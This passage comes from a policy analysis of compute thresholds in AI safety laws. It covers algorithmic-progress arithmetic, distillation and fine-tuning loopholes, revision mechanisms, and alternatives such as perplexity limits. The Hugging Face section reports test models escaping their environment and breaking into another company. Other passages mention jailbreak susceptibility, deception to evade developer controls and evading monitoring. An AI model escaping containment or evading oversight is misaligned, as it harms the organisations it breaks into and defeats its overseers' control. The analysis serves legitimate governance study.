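Anthropic had a reason to publish this, since it supports the company's proposal to lower the American threshold to 10^25. But publishing it also gave competitors figures that developers usually keep private. McCandlish argued that the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most developers, because Anthropic believes that it trains more efficiently and so has more models between the two thresholds. Anthropic may have more of these models, but it already has to follow the EU's rules for the ones it sells in Europe.

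How close a model is to the frontier doesn't determine how dangerous it is. The Carnegie Endowment gives DeepSeek's 2025 models as an example. They fell below the 10^26 threshold, but tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation indicated that they were far easier to hijack or jailbreak (that is, get to ignore their safety training) than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. These results show that two models on the same side of the threshold can differ a great deal in how easily people can misuse them. The results alone don't show that California should have covered DeepSeek, because weak safeguards matter more if the model can do serious damage.

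### What a 2023 training run would take now

Better training methods let a developer reach the same performance with fewer operations. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated how quickly this happened, using models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. If that rate has continued, the compute needed after t months is

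C = C₀ × 2^(−t/h)

where C₀ is the original compute and h is the halving time in months. For a run of 10^26 operations in late 2023, repeated with the methods of late 2026, t is 36 and the result is

10^26 × 2^(−36/8) ≈ 4.4 × 10^24

This is less than half of the EU's threshold and less than a twentieth of California's. The answer depends heavily on the halving time. The last column of the table shows how long better methods would take to cancel out a tenfold cut in a threshold, such as the one Anthropic proposes.

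| Halving time | Compute in late 2026 that matches 10^26 in late 2023 | Time until progress offsets a tenfold cut |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 6.8 × 10^23 | 17 months |
| 8 months | 4.4 × 10^24 | 27 months |
| 14 months | 1.7 × 10^25 | 47 months |

On the two faster estimates, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP is already too high to catch a model as good as one trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2023. On the slowest estimate, it would still catch such a model for a few more months.

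These are rough figures. The data stop in 2023, and Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text rather than how well they hack or do biology. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) attributes most of the gains it can explain to changes that help large training runs much more than small ones. If so, a developer with little computing power has gained less than the formula implies. Recent progress could also be faster than the old trend. McCandlish attributes many of the latest improvements to algorithms, and expects AI systems to speed up this research as they do more of it. Nesov guesses from published charts that the methods that became available in 2026 are worth about three times as much compute.

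Whether a threshold should fall as training becomes more efficient depends on which models the legislature wants to cover. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train. At the eight-month halving rate, a developer could now match it with around 4 × 10^23. The EU chose its threshold partly to cover GPT-4, but few people would now call a model of that ability a frontier risk. A legislature that wants to cover every model above a fixed level of danger should lower its threshold as methods improve. One that wants to cover only the leading models should adjust its threshold to the compute they use, which most people in 2023 expected to mean raising it. McCandlish's statement counts against 10^26 on either view, because some of the leading models are below it.

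### Ability that the count misses

Developers can also add ability in ways that hardly change total compute. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), discusses a different measure, pretraining loss. This is a model's error in predicting text before reinforcement learning, the stage in which it learns from how well it does on tasks. Kaplan explains that the measure leaves out what models learn at that stage, including much of their skill at writing code and solving science problems.

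The figures below compare four OpenAI models on loss and on a general index of capability. *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026) takes them from the article.

| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 was clearly the best of the four at predicting text, but o1 and o3 scored higher on the index. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss as one another, yet their scores rose from 130 to 140.

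Compute is a different measure from loss, and both SB 53 and the AI Act count the operations used in reinforcement learning. But they give every operation equal weight, and going by the figures, some operations seem to add far more ability than others. A developer that uses its next 10^24 operations for reinforcement learning might end up with a much stronger model than one that uses them for training on more text.

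Neither law counts the computing a model does after training, when people use it. A model with 100 billion active parameters performs about 2 × 10^11 operations for each token it writes. If it reasons for 100,000 tokens before answering instead of 1,000, it does 100 times as much computing and may solve a problem it would otherwise have failed, but its training compute is the same.

Distillation causes a similar problem, because a small model can be trained on a large one's outputs. Suppose a large model took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, well above both thresholds, and generates one trillion of the ten trillion tokens used to train a small model with 30 billion parameters. Training the small model takes 1.8 × 10^24 operations. If the large model uses 500 billion parameters for each token, generating the text takes another 10^24, which the EU counts and California does not. Under either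 method, the small model is below both thresholds, even though it was trained on the outputs of a model above both. Of the American frontier laws, only New York's original bill had a clause on distillation, and that clause appears to have been removed.

Legal thresholds also count all operations equally, whether the chip works with numbers stored in 16 bits or, less precisely, in eight. Eight-bit operations typically run twice as fast on older chips, and Nesov puts the difference at 4.4 times for Nvidia's Rubin chips. Two training runs of 10^26 operations can therefore differ widely in how many chips they need and what they cost, which makes it harder for an outsider to estimate the number of operations from a company's hardware.

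### The Hugging Face break-in

In late July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). Frontier laws were supposed to bring this kind of event to officials' attention, but SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the break-in, which the company disclosed voluntarily.

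McCandlish blamed the compute threshold. In IT之家's account of the post, reliance on 10^26 alone had left the incident outside regulation. That may be part of the explanation, but SB 53 also has a demanding definition of a critical safety incident. In the law, which AGORA reproduces, the term covers four kinds of event:

- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or changes to or theft of them, if this results in death or bodily injury
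- harm from a catastrophic risk, which involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage
- loss of control of a frontier model, if this causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke it, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Nobody appears to have died or been injured because of the break-in, and the damage seems to have been far below $1 billion. So OpenAI would have had to report the break-in only if the models had deceived the company in a way that showed a higher catastrophic risk. A model can escape from a badly secured test environment without deceiving anyone.

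This definition probably excluded the incident regardless of the models' training compute. If the models were also below 10^26, SB 53 would have excluded them on that ground too. OpenAI has not published their compute, and outside analysts already estimate that some of its 2025 models exceeded 10^26. California's explanation was that the hack did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). That wording fits the harm test better than the compute test, but it could refer to either.

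The proposed remedies also suggest that the problem lies in the definition. In August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to frontier models that are still in training or evaluation. The proposal would cover conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose that organisation's confidential information, even if nobody was hurt. In November the state published recommendations for strengthening its AI laws. The main ones listed in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) include wider incident reporting and independent testing at every stage of training and use, but not a new compute threshold.

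Senator Wiener, who wrote both bills, thinks Governor Newsom should have signed the earlier one, SB 1047. It had the same threshold of 10^26, so it would have missed the same models. But it defined an incident as an event that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, and one of its examples was a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested. If the models had been large enough, it might have covered the break-in even if no one was hurt.

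Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would have made OpenAI's models more likely to count as frontier models, but the company would probably still have had no duty to report what the models did.

### Startups and the lower threshold

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on AI, thinks 10^25 is too low. In October 2026, a federal bill that Anthropic had drafted with that threshold was circulating in Congress. Sacks accepted that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but warned in a post that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026).

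A fixed threshold will cover smaller companies as computing gets cheaper. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and costs $2 an hour to rent. A training run of 10^25 operations then costs about $14 million. If the rent falls to $1 an hour, the run costs about $7 million, which a well-funded startup could afford. Some of these smaller companies may be training models that the leading laboratories overtook years before.

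"Most of Silicon Valley" is much less plausible. CSIS's count implies only about eighteen models above 10^25 worldwide, and some companies had more than one. Most AI startups have no reason to train a large model from scratch, because they pay to use another company's model or make small changes to one they have downloaded.

A legislature can also exclude small companies by adding a revenue test, as California did in 2025. Lawmakers there added a test of $100 million in annual revenue to the definition of a large developer to avoid overburdening smaller startups, according to the California State Assembly's July analysis. By September they had raised it to $500 million, according to a later Assembly analysis. *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, from the libertarian think tank Reason Foundation, credits the combination of the compute and revenue tests with keeping the law's scope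 clear and narrow for now. Anthropic's proposal also targets large developers, according to IT之家, so the disagreement may be mostly about how the bill defines "large".

A revenue test answers Sacks's objection, but it makes a rule more likely to miss a dangerous model. Revenue measures how much a company sells, which has little to do with how dangerous its model is. A laboratory could raise $2 billion from investors and train a very capable model before it sold anything. SB 53 limits this problem, since the laboratory would still have to file the basic reports. The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot measure, instead uses several measures of size, including $1 billion in capital raised for AI, 500 employees working on AI, and training compute above 10^26. The laboratory in the example would meet the capital test even with no revenue.

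### A company that adapts a large open model

The harder case for a low threshold is a small company that fine-tunes someone else's model. Suppose a medical software firm downloads Llama 3.1 405B, which took 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, and trains it on another billion tokens of medical text. By the usual formula, this takes

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × 10^9 ≈ 2.4 × 10^21

operations. At $2 an hour for the chips, it costs less than $4,000. The firm has added less than a hundredth of one percent to the model's training compute.

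If a law counts all the training that went into the model and treats whoever last changed it as the developer, the firm has become a frontier developer by spending $4,000. This hardly matters for Llama at a threshold of 10^26, because the model is below it, but it matters a lot at 10^25. Congress therefore could not replace 10^26 with 10^25 and leave the rest of the law for later.

Lawmakers have several ways to exempt a firm like this. Under the EU's one-third rule, it would become the provider of a new model only if it trained Llama on more than five trillion tokens. In AGORA's copy of SB 1047, the separate test for fine-tuning required more than $10 million of computing. SB 53's definition of a frontier developer also seems to exclude the firm. A federal law with a threshold of 10^25 could copy any of these rules.

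All three approaches assume that a small amount of training changes the risk only slightly. That is reasonable when the training is on medical text, but a small amount of training can also remove a model's safeguards. A compute test can't distinguish between the two, and raising or lowering the threshold would not help, because both kinds of fine-tuning use very little compute.

### A first filter or the only one

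Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab at the AI company Cohere, predicted many of these problems in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, so governments that rely on thresholds overestimate how well anyone can predict what a model of a given size will do. She expected the thresholds, as then used, to fail to reduce risk.

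In one example, Hooker compared Falcon 180B, released in 2023, with Llama 3 8B, which came out the next year and outperformed it with less than a twentieth of the parameters. By the 6ND formula, the smaller model used about a fifth of the compute. Hooker also pointed out that developers can improve a finished model with little further training, for example by letting it reason for longer or use other software.

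Heim and Koessler agree that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk, but they defend it as a first filter because it can be estimated before training starts. Officials can't test the model at that point, and by the time they know how many people use it, any harm may already have happened. In Heim and Koessler's approach, crossing the threshold leads to notification and closer examination, and the findings determine which precautions the developer must take.

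The disagreement is therefore mainly about what happens to models above the threshold and to those below it. The rules that use these thresholds differ a good deal on both points.

| Rule | If a model above the threshold seems harmless | If a model below the threshold seems dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | The company still has to report on it | Officials could have changed the definition |
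| EU AI Act | The provider can argue against the classification | The Commission can designate it |
| California SB 53 | The developer still has the duties | The legislature would have to change the law |
| South Korea's decree | The duties don't apply unless two other conditions hold | The decree has no duties for it |

The EU comes closest to what Heim and Koessler recommend. Biden's order also fitted their idea fairly well, because it mostly required reporting. California's ballot measure would add a capability requirement to its size tests, much as South Korea's decree adds other conditions to its threshold. These extra conditions protect developers of large but harmless models, but they do nothing about dangerous models that are too small to meet the size criteria.

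A first filter should be set low, because officials can later exempt a harmless model but can't examine one that the filter missed. California instead chose the higher of the two numbers and gave officials no power to add models below it. The light duties partly make up for this, since the developer of a harmless model above the threshold has little more than paperwork to do. But light duties are also an argument for a lower threshold, because covering more models would add little burden.

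For the 10^26 threshold, Hooker's forecast has held up better than Heim and Koessler's defence. A threshold is failing even as a filter if frontier models can fall below it. The case against 10^25 is weaker for now. Some of the models that California's threshold misses are probably above the EU's, and the EU has a second way to cover those that aren't. If Hooker's argument is correct, this will not last, and estimates of algorithmic progress suggest that she is right.

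### The same gap in several laws

Most of these faults, such as failing to count computing after training, would exist even if only one government used a compute threshold. Copying the threshold adds a different problem because all the laws then miss the same models.

A very capable model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations would not count as a frontier model in California, New York or South Korea, because all three set their threshold at 10^26. If each had chosen its own figure, even badly, one of them might have set it low enough to include the model. Among the laws with a compute threshold, only the EU's currently presumes that such a model needs special attention, because its negotiators picked a lower number for a different purpose. If they had copied the American figure, none of these laws would do so.

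This complicates Anthropic's proposal. Lowering the American threshold to 10^25 would cover more of today's leading models, and having the same threshold in Europe and America would be simpler for developers. But on the eight-month estimate, better methods would offset the whole change in a little over two years, and both thresholds would then miss the same models.

A number can also be copied into a law that is harder to amend. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that California's legislature passes hundreds of substantive bills a year and receives annual advice on SB 53's definitions. Congress can take years to update a law even when its members broadly agree. A threshold that California could fix in one session might stay wrong in a federal statute for much longer. After three years, on the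 central estimate, 10^26 operations would accomplish more than twenty times as much training as they did at the start.

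## Who can change a copied number, and what could replace it

A government that copies a threshold doesn't automatically get later corrections to it. If California replaced 10^26, New York and South Korea would keep the old number until someone there changed it too. How long a badly placed threshold lasts therefore depends partly on who can revise it.

### Who can revise each threshold

The European Commission can change the 10^25 threshold without a new law. Article 51 of the AI Act directs it to do so by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, when necessary to keep up with the state of the art, for example because algorithms have improved or hardware has become more efficient. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, then have three months to object, or six if either asks for more time.

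The Commission also has less need to change the number, because it can designate individual models below it. According to a California working group's 2025 summary of the European approach, quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), the Commission can consider a model's parameter count, dataset size, training cost, energy use, test results and reach. One benchmark for reach is 10,000 registered business users. A scientific panel can also alert the Commission to a model that the numeric criteria don't cover.

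South Korea's threshold is in a presidential decree, so the government can revise it without asking parliament to amend the AI Basic Act. The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois are statutes, which their legislatures can amend.

None of the main thresholds appears to have changed by early December 2026. The closest thing to a formal proposal to change one is Anthropic's draft federal bill, which would set a threshold of 10^25 in a new law instead of amending an existing one.

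### California's yearly review

SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after, whether and how to update three definitions. They are meant to cover models at the frontier of AI development ("frontier model"), developers at that frontier ("frontier developer"), and well-resourced frontier developers ("large frontier developer"). The Carnegie Endowment explains the review as a response to improving algorithms. In August 2026, California's list of reports owed to the Legislature showed no filing under this provision.

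The department can only advise. An earlier draft of SB 53 let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the bill covered, but Senator Wiener's amendments of September 2025, meant to address opponents' concerns, replaced that power with the yearly report. The change is defensible, since the Attorney General also enforces the law and could have widened the group of companies open to penalties, but it makes the threshold much slower to correct.

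If the department recommends a lower number on 1 January 2027 and the Legislature adopts it that year, the new number would normally take effect on 1 January 2028. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that better software cuts the compute needed for a given level of capability about sixfold each year. At that rate, 10^26 operations at the end of 2027 would achieve as much as 6 × 10^26 did at the start. The Legislature may also not agree to the change. Reason Foundation, which likes the law's narrow scope, is unsure whether the department can persuade lawmakers to keep updating the threshold.

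The timing of the first review is also unlucky. The department invited comments from academics, companies and the public, but said it would review only those received before 1 June 2026. The break-in at Hugging Face came in late July. Anthropic disclosed in December that most of its 2026 Claude models took fewer than 10^26 operations, as 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) also reports. The department can still use this evidence, because the law requires it to assess recent developments for itself.

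### When California has to match a copy of its own number

The department must consult interested groups and look at similar thresholds in international standards and in federal law, guidance or regulations on catastrophic risk. It should prefer definitions that are simple, that developers can apply early and that outsiders can verify. If a federal law or regulation has adopted a definition, the department "shall align with" it to the extent consistent with SB 53's purposes.

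There are good reasons for such a clause. Reason Foundation warns that if five or ten more states wrote their own definitions, developers could face a dozen rulebooks. It suggests that states keep their definitions aligned by following the same national and international standards. The clause would also work well if Congress studied the question independently and picked a better number.

The main federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, took 10^26 and much of its wording from California. If Congress passed it, California's department would have to recommend keeping 10^26 to match a federal number that itself came from California.

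Nobody in this sequence has to check whether 10^26 picks out the right models. A department official who compared the two definitions would find that they agree, but this would be very weak evidence that the number is right, because one definition is a copy of the other.

Several details limit the problem. The department does not have to consider the FRONTIER Act until Congress passes it, because a bill is not a federal law, guidance or regulation. Alignment also applies only to the department's recommendations, which the Legislature can ignore. Most importantly, the department can depart from a federal definition that conflicts with the law's purposes. It could argue that a definition meant to cover models at the frontier fails if it leaves out some of the best ones. But SB 53's findings also mention sparing smaller companies, which a cautious official could cite as a reason to keep the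 federal number.

The clause does not give the EU's 10^25 threshold the same weight. The AI Act is not federal law, and it is debatable whether one bloc's statute counts as an "international standard". In its analysis, the Assembly committee interprets the duty more broadly, as covering standards and guidance from other jurisdictions, so the department may well consider the European threshold, but it does not have to align with it.

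The remaining factors favour compute over most of its rivals. The working group had recommended a way to replace the metric as well as change the number, and the department may propose criteria based on what a model can do. But developers could not apply such criteria before training. Compute does less well on verification, since outsiders overestimated Claude's compute. It is a simple measure but can still be misstated, as in the Assembly committee's analysis, which describes SB 1047's threshold as 10^26 operations *per second* and so confuses an amount of computing with a speed.

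### Why two states might both wait

In a coordination game, each player's best choice depends on what the others do. Suppose states A and B both use 10^26 and would both be better off with 10^25. With invented payoffs, each state gets 2 under the old number, and moving to the new one adds 2 by improving its coverage. But a state that moves alone loses 3, because developers complain about following two definitions and threaten to take their business elsewhere. A state that stays put while the other moves gains 1, because its officials can read the extra safety reports for free.

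| | B keeps 10^26 | B moves to 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps 10^26 | A gets 2, B gets 2 | A gets 3, B gets 1 |
| A moves to 10^25 | A gets 1, B gets 3 | A gets 4, B gets 4 |

Both states prefer the bottom right corner. But if B keeps the old number, A gets 2 by keeping it and only 1 by moving, and the same is true for B if A keeps it. If A thinks B will move with probability p, it expects 1 + 3p from moving and 2 + p from staying. Moving is better only if p is more than one half.

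If A moves first and B can see this, B gets 4 by following and 3 by not following, so A's main concern is how long B will take. A is 1 worse off than before while it is alone, and 2 better off than before once B follows. On the eight-month estimate of algorithmic progress, better methods would cancel out a tenfold cut after about 27 months. If these payoffs accrue monthly, A gains overall only if B follows within 18 months. A legislature that waits for a yearly report and then takes a year to act could miss that deadline.

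A change by a large jurisdiction could break the deadlock. If Congress adopted 10^25, California's department would have to recommend the same number unless it conflicted with the law's purposes, and the other states could expect California to follow. The clause requiring that recommendation could then help replace a copied number, although it might otherwise lock one in.

A shared standards body could change the number for everyone at once, as the Basel Committee did with its rules on bank capital, but no comparable body sets compute thresholds. A serious incident could also make the old number look worse. If a model just below the 10^26 threshold caused a disaster, and the value of keeping that threshold fell from 2 to 0, A would change its threshold even if B didn't. The Hugging Face break-in has not had this effect, probably because the narrow definition of an incident was the more obvious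 fault.

The problem may be smaller than the model suggests. Most large developers already deal with the 10^25 threshold in Europe, and SB 53's duties are fairly light. If a second definition lowers a state's payoff by only 1 instead of 3, a state that moves alone gets 3 and has no reason to wait. The American thresholds may have stayed the same simply because the laws are new and California's first review isn't due until January.

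### Thresholds that move by themselves

The table compares the main alternatives to a fixed compute threshold. Perplexity, in the last row, measures how well a model predicts text.

| Alternative | Cost to apply | Ease of checking | How a developer could game it | Ease of copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold that falls each year | Low | Same as now | Start a large run before the next cut | Very easy |
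| Share of the largest training run | Moderate | Hard, because rivals keep their figures secret | Under-report its own compute | Easy to write down, hard to apply |
| Revenue or spending test | Low | Fairly easy from company accounts | Move spending to a partner | Easy, but the amount may not suit |
| Duties on the whole company | High | Inspectors need access | Control what inspectors see or publish | Easy to write down, but needs inspectors |
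| Capability trigger | High | Testers need the model and good tests | Test the model badly | Hard |
| Perplexity limit | Moderate | Needs a shared test text and auditors | Worsen the score without weakening the model | Easy to copy the number, hard to copy the test |

An indexed threshold follows a formula, so nobody has to pass a new law each time methods improve. If the legislature starts at C₀ and divides the threshold by r each year, then after t years it is

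C₀ ÷ r^t

The difficulty is choosing r. Reason Foundation says that algorithmic efficiency has often doubled every 16 months, which makes r about 1.7. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research in which progress equalled a doubling of compute every nine months, or about 2.5 times a year. Epoch AI's estimate is about six. A threshold that started at 10^26 would fall to these levels after three years:

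| Source of the rate | Threshold after three years |
|---|---|
| Reason Foundation | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| Epoch AI | 4.6 × 10^23 |

The highest of these figures is about 45 times the lowest, so choosing the rate could matter more than choosing between 10^25 and 10^26. At the fastest rate, the threshold would soon be close to the 10^23 that the EU uses to decide whether a model is general-purpose. A legislature that wanted to cover only the leading developers would then also cover many others.

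An indexed threshold would be about as easy to copy as a fixed one, but a legislature could copy it slightly wrong. If a second state adopted a threshold of 10^26, divided by 2.5 each year, but started counting a year after the first state, its threshold would always be 2.5 times as high as the first state's. If the rate itself was wrong, the threshold in every state that copied it would be further from the right level each year.

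A relative threshold avoids guessing a rate. The law could cover any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run in the past year. If the largest run took 5 × 10^26 operations, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25. But developers usually keep their totals secret, so a company could not work out whether it was covered without figures from its rivals. A government would have to collect those figures and announce a threshold, and each country that copied the rule would have to do the same or trust another government's number. The law could also miss one of the world's best models if an efficient developer trained it with less than a tenth of the largest run's compute.

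### Counting money or regulating companies

A spending test works better than a compute threshold for efficient developers, because it can count spending on the researchers and failed experiments behind a good algorithm as well as on the final training run. According to Reason Foundation, Michigan's House Bill 4668 has no compute threshold and would cover any entity that spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model. If each chip costs $2 an hour, $5 million buys about 3.6 × 10^24 operations, so the bill could reach models below both main compute thresholds. The $100 million test would exclude most startups.

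A spending threshold would rely on accounts that companies already keep and auditors know how to check. The main difficulty is deciding how much a company spent on one model when the same staff and data served five. A developer could also stay under the threshold by having a partner buy the chips, although a law can count affiliated companies together, as SB 53 does for revenue. Another country could easily copy a $100 million threshold, but inflation would gradually widen the law's coverage, and the amount doesn't directly measure danger. Spending $100 million on advertising chatbots doesn't make a company riskier, so the law would have to define which spending counts.

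Spending tests fit naturally with a larger change, regulating the company instead of each model. Such a law could cover models that a developer uses internally and never releases. Anthropic's chart of its own progress includes three such models, from August, September and November 2026, according to 机器之心. Under a company-wide rule, it would also matter less whether an updated model counts as a new one.

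Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes measures that a regulator could track at this level: how much AI research is done by AI, how well people can oversee and intervene in what AI agents do, and how the company divides its computing between different uses. Outsiders can't see any of these without the company's help.

Even with that help, the public may not learn much. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could share their highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations. A government with legal powers could demand more evidence, but one that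 copied the law without hiring capable inspectors would mostly get a list of regulated companies.

Capability triggers raise the same access problem, and the tests are hard to design. They come closest to what lawmakers care about, since a model that can help build a biological weapon is dangerous however little it cost. They would probably work best as the second step in an approach like Heim and Koessler's, after compute or spending determines which developers must run tests. A legislature that copied only the first step would have the paperwork without deciding what counts as too dangerous.

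### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published figures on how well the company's models predict text. Pachocki argued that developers should use this measure, which none of the existing laws uses, to compare models and inform shared safety standards.

To calculate perplexity, a tester gives a model some text it has not seen and records the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities, and

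perplexity = e^loss

where e is about 2.718 and the logarithms are natural ones. If a model gives every correct token a probability of one quarter, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options each time. If better training raises the probability to one third, the perplexity falls to 3. Lower is better.

Pachocki suggested that developers agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross a limit until people could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, called on 30 November for agreed limits on how intelligent AI becomes, with safeguards in place before each step up. A developer that reached a perplexity limit would have to stop, whereas one that crosses California's 10^26 threshold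 has to file reports.

Perplexity has an advantage over compute because it falls when a developer finds a better training method, even if compute stays the same. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, called perplexity "directionally much better than just compute" for this reason (quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026). Researchers can also forecast loss before a large run, so a developer would have some idea whether it would reach a limit.

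The largest fault of a perplexity limit is that it misses progress made after pretraining. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. A limit just below GPT-4's perplexity would have allowed much of the progress in between, most of which came from later stages of training. The graph may also be imprecise, since OpenAI admits that it had only a small amount of unseen text to test on.

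### Kaplan's reply and the problem of gaming

Kaplan welcomed the proposal on 4 December and published Anthropic's own curve, but listed three drawbacks, summarised in 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026). First, a limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 is more capable. Second, a developer could change its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model, at almost no cost. Third, if a limit applied only to pretraining, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that behave in ways people didn't intend. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise, contributed to some recent incidents.

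Alongside loss, Kaplan would track a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Lorica similarly argues in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) that AI's share of the research and the quality of monitoring deserve at least as much attention as the usual performance measures. These additions would fill the gap in the perplexity measure but would also bring back the problems of designing tests and getting access.

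Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example of gaming a perplexity limit. A developer could build a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model would assign zero probability to the first Z in the test text, so its perplexity would be infinite. This trick would be obvious, but a developer could do something subtler with its training data or with how it splits text into tokens. Larsen and colleagues think auditors would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps retrain the model briefly to bring out abilities the developer had hidden. It might sometimes be unclear whether a change was cheating or ordinary research.

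They also worry that developers could keep discovering better methods without using them while the limit is in force, then catch up very quickly once someone relaxed or broke it. They still think a perplexity limit would be better than nothing if a reasonable third party judged compliance, though they prefer other ways to slow development.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. Among reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, those with the same perplexity still improved about 52% as fast as the best ones did, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If the best models gained 10 points a year on a capability index, models held at a fixed perplexity might still gain about five. It is far from certain that this applies to closed models, especially since a limit would give companies a new reason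 to pursue improvements it didn't cover.

A perplexity limit would be harder to copy than 10^26, because the score depends on the test text and on how a model splits text into tokens. Two developers could both report a loss of 0.9 and have models of quite different quality. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily create one dataset for all the leading companies. The third party would have to keep the text secret and test models for any government that adopted the limit. If many governments did so, one body could correct the number for all of them, but they would all overlook the same progress in reinforcement learning.
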